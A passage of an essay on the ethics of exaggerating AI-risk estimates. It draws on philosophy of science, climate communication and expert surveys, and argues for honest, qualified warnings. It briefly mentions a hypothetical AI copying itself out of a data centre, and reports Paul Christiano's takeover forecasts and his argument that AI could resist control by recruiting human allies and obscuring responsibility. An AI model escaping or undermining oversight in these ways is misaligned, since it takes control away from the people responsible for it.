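John's position is less permissive than it sounds. Suppose a climate scientist has a hunch that the sea will rise by two metres, but the evidence that meets her field's usual standards supports only one. If she put sincerity first, she would tell people two metres. John cares more about whether people can rely on science as an institution, so he would want her to report one metre. Openness can also mislead people who have an idealised picture of research. If they read scientists' private emails and find quarrels and guesswork, they may lose trust in sound work.

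Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as permitting scientists to lie when this sustains public trust, and rejects that position. Moore considers it paternalistic in the same way as the doctors who hid cancer diagnoses. *Lying increases trust in science* agrees with John that openness can reduce trust, finding that it does so when the news is bad, though it raises trust when the news is good. But the paper proposes to solve this problem by teaching people that science is fallible. Openness about bad news doesn't always lower trust, either. In the experiments by Petersen, Bor and colleagues described earlier, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust in the health authorities.

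None of this helps an advocate who triples her estimate to 30%, because *Scientific deceit* (John, 2018) also proposes a prohibition on "wishful speaking". Just as a wishful thinker believes something because he would like it to be true, a wishful speaker asserts something because she would like other people to believe it. The advocate says 30% because of what will happen if people believe it. So even a philosopher who denies that scientists have a basic duty to be honest would object to her claim.

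John's argument raises a harder question for honest advocates. A researcher whose gut feeling is that the risk is 30%, but who can defend only 10% with evidence, could sincerely give either number. John's argument supports giving the 10%. She could also give both and explain which is which.

### Advocates who fool themselves

Everything so far assumes that the advocate knows what she believes and why she is lying. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, questions whether people know their own motives that well. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for their own. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, feeling that it would be noble to seize power is poor evidence that doing so would help anyone. So he recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the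 good of the tribe, even when cheating seems certain to help.

Yudkowsky's example is power, but exaggeration also brings rewards. An advocate who puts the risk at 30% may get more interviews and donations than one who puts it at 10%, and that would give her a selfish reason to believe that citing the higher number also saves lives.

Suppose 100 advocates are each considering an exaggeration, and only ten of the exaggerations would do more good than harm. The advocates correctly approve nine of those ten, but they also wrongly approve a fifth (18) of the 90 harmful ones. Only nine of the 27 approved exaggerations are justified, so an advocate who is convinced that her lie would help has a one-in-three chance of being right. That chance depends on how often such lies help. If half of the 100 would do more good than harm, advocates with the same error rates would be right about 82% of the lies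 they approved. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs evidence that noble lies usually go wrong, and nobody has counted how often they do.

He defends such rules on consequentialist grounds, as a guide to how creatures like us should make decisions, and doesn't think they are right in themselves. He wouldn't impose them on a well-designed AI that made accurate estimates and wasn't prone to corruption by power. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could accept all of this and still hold that secret lies are sometimes right. They could add that almost nobody should trust herself to identify those cases, so hardly anyone would belong to Sidgwick's enlightened few.

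An advocate who has come to believe her own inflated figure may inflate it again. Suppose she first estimated the risk at 10%, told the public 30%, and came to believe it. If she then decides that the public needs a stronger push and triples the figure again, she will say 90%. That is nine times her original estimate, though she thought each lie was small and well judged. Advocates who use one another's figures as evidence can inflate an estimate collectively in the same way, even if none of them exaggerates more than once.

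### An exception for emergencies

Most people who reject Kant's view would allow a lie to prevent a disaster. In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, writing about the rise of fascism, argued that democracies might have to violate their fundamental principles temporarily to survive. Pearson considers whether the same reasoning could excuse exaggeration, and would allow exaggeration only as a last resort. An AI catastrophe could be worse than anything Loewenstein had in mind, so an advocate might think that if lying is ever justified, it must be justified in her case.

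It is easy to imagine an emergency that would justify a lie. Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI system is copying itself out of a data centre. A guard can cut the power, but he has orders to do so only for a fire, and there is no time to reach his manager. The engineer shouts "Fire!" Her lie deceives one person for a few minutes, and she can explain it to him within the hour. He would very probably be glad she told it. The lie also passes Bok's test, because a company could openly adopt a policy allowing engineers to do this, and its guards would still cut the power when they heard the shout.

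Campaigning for a law is different, even when the danger is just as great. It takes months, so an advocate has time to make an honest case and her opponents have time to answer it. Voters who believe the inflated figure won't learn the truth until after the law passes, if ever. They may also need to believe her next warning, which is why the size of the catastrophe didn't settle the expected-value calculation in the previous section.

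Somebody also has to decide that an emergency has begun. The engineer could see the system copying itself, and her employer could question her about it the next day. A health minister with emergency powers has to answer to parliament and the courts, though the mask advice of 2020 shows that even officials can mishandle a shortage. AI risk advocates appoint themselves to make this decision. If 20 of them each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it was time to lie, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would do so. If they all talked to one another, a mistake would be less likely to happen somewhere but more likely to spread to everyone.

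The advocates' opponents could claim the exception too. Someone who sincerely believes that advanced AI would soon cure cancer could argue that he may tell politicians the risk is zero, because millions will die if fear makes them delay it. If high stakes entitle an advocate to say the risk is 30%, it is hard to see why they don't entitle this opponent to say it is zero. Voters would then get false figures from both sides on the subject where they most need true ones.

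Yudkowsky also argues in *Prices or Bindings?* that if people can guess you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they will stop believing you at exactly that moment. One reader objected that someone trying to save humanity should consult established ethical theories without deferring to them, and that we ultimately have only our own judgment to trust.

The essay opens with a case that seems to support lying for the public's good. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry that was carrying material for the German nuclear programme, and 18 people died. Many people think Haukelid was right, and killing civilians is worse than exaggerating a risk. But his plan would have worked even if nobody ever trusted him again, whereas a warning works only if people believe it.

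## How strong can an honest warning be?

An advocate who has decided not to exaggerate still has to choose what to say in a 30-second interview. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem to *Discover* magazine in October 1989. Scientists, he said, promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified ..." he said. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he hoped "that means being both".

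### How critics shortened the quotation

Critics often quote only the sentence about scary scenarios, which makes Schneider seem to recommend exaggeration. ClimateSight's *the schneider quote* (2009) describes a Detroit editorial that attacked him in this way. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society. In a passage that DeSmog reproduces, he said that some forecasts are "knowingly exaggerated or false" and then quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue was in print.

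Schneider replied that he had been complaining about sound bites. He used "being honest" to mean covering all the caveats in depth and "being effective" to mean presenting all the plausible threats, and nobody gets enough airtime for either. He said his critics almost always left out the last line and the phrase "double ethical bind".

This is a convincing account of what he meant, but his original wording was risky. A "balance" between honesty and effectiveness suggests that a speaker may give up some honesty, and "I hope" is weaker than "we must". By his definition, though, the speaker gives up only completeness. She can leave out most caveats without misleading anyone, as long as her listeners don't end up more confident than she is. The critics who shortened his words misled people through selective emphasis.

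Schneider recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. For a 10% risk, an advocate could describe a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet, which hardly anyone would point at their own head. He also recommended writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that people who want the caveats can find them. He wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. In an earlier editorial, Schneider (1988) wrote that scientists who try to make the world better should be open about their values.

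### Erring towards too little drama

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to understate the danger, because they demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for unsurprising ones. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". Schneider's critics had assumed that climate scientists were exaggerating.

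Much of their evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. In 2001 it predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out any rapid change in how the polar ice sheets flow, because the available models couldn't predict it reliably. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

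Fear of false alarms may be part of the explanation. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and a *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Arctic ozone later fell to a record low in the winter of 2010–11. Brysse and colleagues ask what scientists are preserving their credibility for, if not to alert people to real hazards.

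In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt calls these examples "weak tea". He thinks they show that scientists prefer what they can calculate, not that they avoid drama. He also points to scientists who made dramatic predictions on poor evidence, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. He and others criticised that forecast for its lack of physics. A fellow scientist replied in the comments that such forecasts are exceptions, and that anyone who makes one risks ridicule and public attack. Schmidt also considers a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists play down the danger to keep people hopeful, but he sees little evidence that they do this or that it would work.

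Plaisance (2025), in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, reports that in 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. The projected total was close, but the IPCC underestimated the most dramatic part, the contribution of melting ice sheets, as Brysse and colleagues would expect. That estimate was more than 2 centimetres too low, so the IPCC must have overestimated other contributions by about 1.

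Forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* revisits the 2022 existential risk tournament described earlier. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

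An advocate therefore can't treat these misses as proof that experts underestimate the chance of extinction. If she has other reasons to think they do, she can raise her own estimate and explain why. However, if she believes the chance is 10% but says 20% to make up for other people's caution, she is exaggerating.

### When weak evidence justifies a warning

Scientists never have complete proof, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

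The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the idea to experiments on whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. If toxicologists set a stricter statistical standard, they will raise fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but miss more dangerous ones. They can't reduce both errors without a better experiment, so they have to consider which error is worse. For AI, failing to warn of a real catastrophe would be far worse than calling for some unnecessary safety tests. An advocate can therefore reasonably give a warning on evidence that would be too weak for physicists to announce a new particle.

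Suppose precautions cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50. They are worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 50, or 2%. An honest estimate of 10% is enough to justify them, since they would save an average of 5 units, five times their cost. Even a critic who puts the risk at 3% should support them, since they would still save an average of 1.5 units.

That example assumes that the precautions remove the whole risk. The table shows what happens if they remove only part of it.

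| Share of the risk removed | Lowest risk that justifies a cost of 1 | Benefit if the risk is 10% | Apparent benefit if she says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 5 | 25 |
| Half | 4% | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| A fifth | 10% | 1 | 5 |
| A tenth | 20% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the first two rows, the advocate doesn't need to exaggerate. In the last row, the precautions cost twice what they are worth, and she would hide this from her audience, and perhaps from herself, by saying 50%.

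High stakes can justify acting on a small probability, but they don't make the probability larger. In *Values in Science*, Douglas says that values may help a scientist judge whether the evidence is sufficient but may not serve as evidence themselves, because that would be wishful thinking. An advocate who raises her estimate from 10% to 50% because extinction would be so terrible counts the stakes twice, since the expected loss is already the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. The stakes are a reason to act on the 10% estimate.

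Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, thought scientists could avoid these value judgments by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that anyone who reports a probability of 10% has already accepted the hypothesis that 10% is correct, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers Jeffrey. Even if Rudner is right, high stakes give an advocate a reason to check her estimate more carefully or to report a range such as 3% to 20%, but not to move the whole range upwards.

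Douglas suggests watching how people respond to new evidence. If good safety results never lower an advocate's estimate of the danger, the advocate may care about only one kind of mistake, or may be letting values take the place of evidence. Douglas thinks either would give other people grounds not to rely on the advocate.

### Rewriting an inflated warning

An advocate can do a lot within these limits. She can describe the harm vividly, give a range and its source, and separate what would happen if companies build a system from whether they will build it. She can present the worst case as the worst case, mention who disagrees, and tell people what they can do and why it would help. Suppose she has drafted this for a radio interview:

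> Experts agree that AI companies will build superintelligence within three years, and that it will kill us all. Wake up before it's too late!

The advocate first needs a real source for what experts think. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. In it, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. If the advocate finds these figures reasonable, she has to replace "it will kill us all" with "one in ten", which weakens the warning more than any other change.

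She also has to keep the "if". In the survey, rapid progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. If she considers the rapid and slow scenarios equally likely and ignores anything in between, her overall estimate should be about 6%, so quoting 10% without the condition would overstate the danger. The condition also helps her case, because a law might prevent a danger that depends on what companies build, whereas "will build" makes the outcome sound inevitable. She should drop "within three years" as well, because even with rapid progress the median expert gave only a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030.

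"Us all" also goes beyond the survey, but the accurate version is nearly as alarming. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, and she can ask listeners to imagine losing one in every ten people they know. She can then add that nobody would survive the worst case.

Some people will dispute any expert survey. In an earlier one, by the research group AI Impacts, half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics objected to the framing of the question and to a preoccupation with speculative dangers. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar results. The advocate has no time to explain this on the radio, but she can say that some experts think the figures are too high. In the vaccine experiments described earlier,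 giving a range didn't make people less willing to act.

Last, she replaces "Wake up" with a request, since warnings work better when they say that the recommended action helps. Her new version takes about a minute to read aloud:

> Researchers asked AI experts what could happen if, by 2030, companies build AI that is as good as the best humans at almost everything. The typical expert saw a one-in-ten chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 800 million people. That would be like losing one in ten people you know, and in the worst case nobody would survive. If AI advances slowly, the typical estimate falls to one in fifty, and some experts think both numbers are too high. I wouldn't board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Congress is considering a bill that would make companies pass independent safety tests before they release a new model. The tests won't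 catch everything, but they would give the government a chance to stop a dangerous system. Please email your representative this week.

If the presenter gives her only ten seconds, she could say, "The typical AI expert in a recent survey saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe this century if AI advances fast. Tell Congress to require safety tests." That leaves out what counts as a catastrophe, so she should be ready to explain if he asks.

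Nobody has tested whether the new version persuades as many people as the old one. The new version is less frightening, but experiments have found no detectable gain from raising fear beyond a moderate level, and the old version didn't tell listeners what to do.

### Slogans and headlines

A placard has little room for qualifications. The book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also works as a slogan, and it includes a condition but no doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is roughly true, so they can use it honestly even if they are wrong. An advocate who puts the risk at 10% would be exaggerating if she used it. She could instead print "One in ten is too many", or a demand such as "Test it before you sell it", which makes no forecast.

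Adding "could" to a slogan is a poor way to avoid overstating the danger. Anyone who thinks the chance is above zero can truthfully say "AI could kill us all", so readers learn almost nothing about how likely the speaker thinks that is. Before printing placards, an advocate could show one to a few dozen strangers and ask how likely they think she considers a catastrophe. If most of them say 80% and her own estimate is much lower, she should choose other words.

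Schneider's advice to write at several lengths helps only people who read past the slogan. "AI 2027" published median forecasts later than the year in its title, but many people knew only the title.

Advocates also have little control over headlines. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a long interview that was titled, in part, "could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). According to the summary underneath, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of AI that powerful within a year if nobody slows down, but the title leaves out both the probability and the condition.

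An AI system that can overthrow a government might not do so. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate for an actual takeover as about 10%. If this estimate and his estimate for the capability cover the same period and conditions, and only AI that powerful could take over, his estimates imply that such a system would do so about 30% of the time. Constantin's headline gives the outcome, the period, the probability and whose estimate it is in only 12 words.

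An advocate can make accurate headlines more likely by putting the number and the condition in the same sentence as the alarming claim. Schneider put his hope of being both effective and honest in a separate sentence, which his critics could easily leave out.

### When a sincere estimate sounds extreme

Christiano began his first lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. "High" is vague. A 10% risk in each of the three years would come to about 27% overall, but some listeners will have assumed he meant more than 50%. He was clearer that a takeover meant AI systems would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

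He also explained how AI systems might resist control. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that they could recruit human allies and make it unclear who was responsible for what was happening. Listeners can assess an explanation like this even if they can't check his probability.

If Christiano believes all this, a milder warning would understate his view, so he has good reason to speak plainly, as Soares advises. But his audience also needs to know how unusual his view is. The median expert in the 2026 survey put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because a takeover might kill less than a tenth of humanity, but the contrast would help listeners judge how much of the warning rests on his own judgment.

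Advocates who sincerely believe their warnings still have a duty to check them carefully. Douglas argues that because people tend to believe scientists, scientists have a duty not to be reckless or negligent in what they claim. An advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% should ask a well-informed sceptic to go through her reasoning, and work out what evidence would lower her estimate. If her estimate is still 90% afterwards, she should say so, and add that most experts give much lower figures.

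Some listeners will still think she is a crank. She can tell them they don't have to accept her 90% estimate to support safety tests. She can then make the case using their own estimate, as 3% was enough for the critic in the earlier example.
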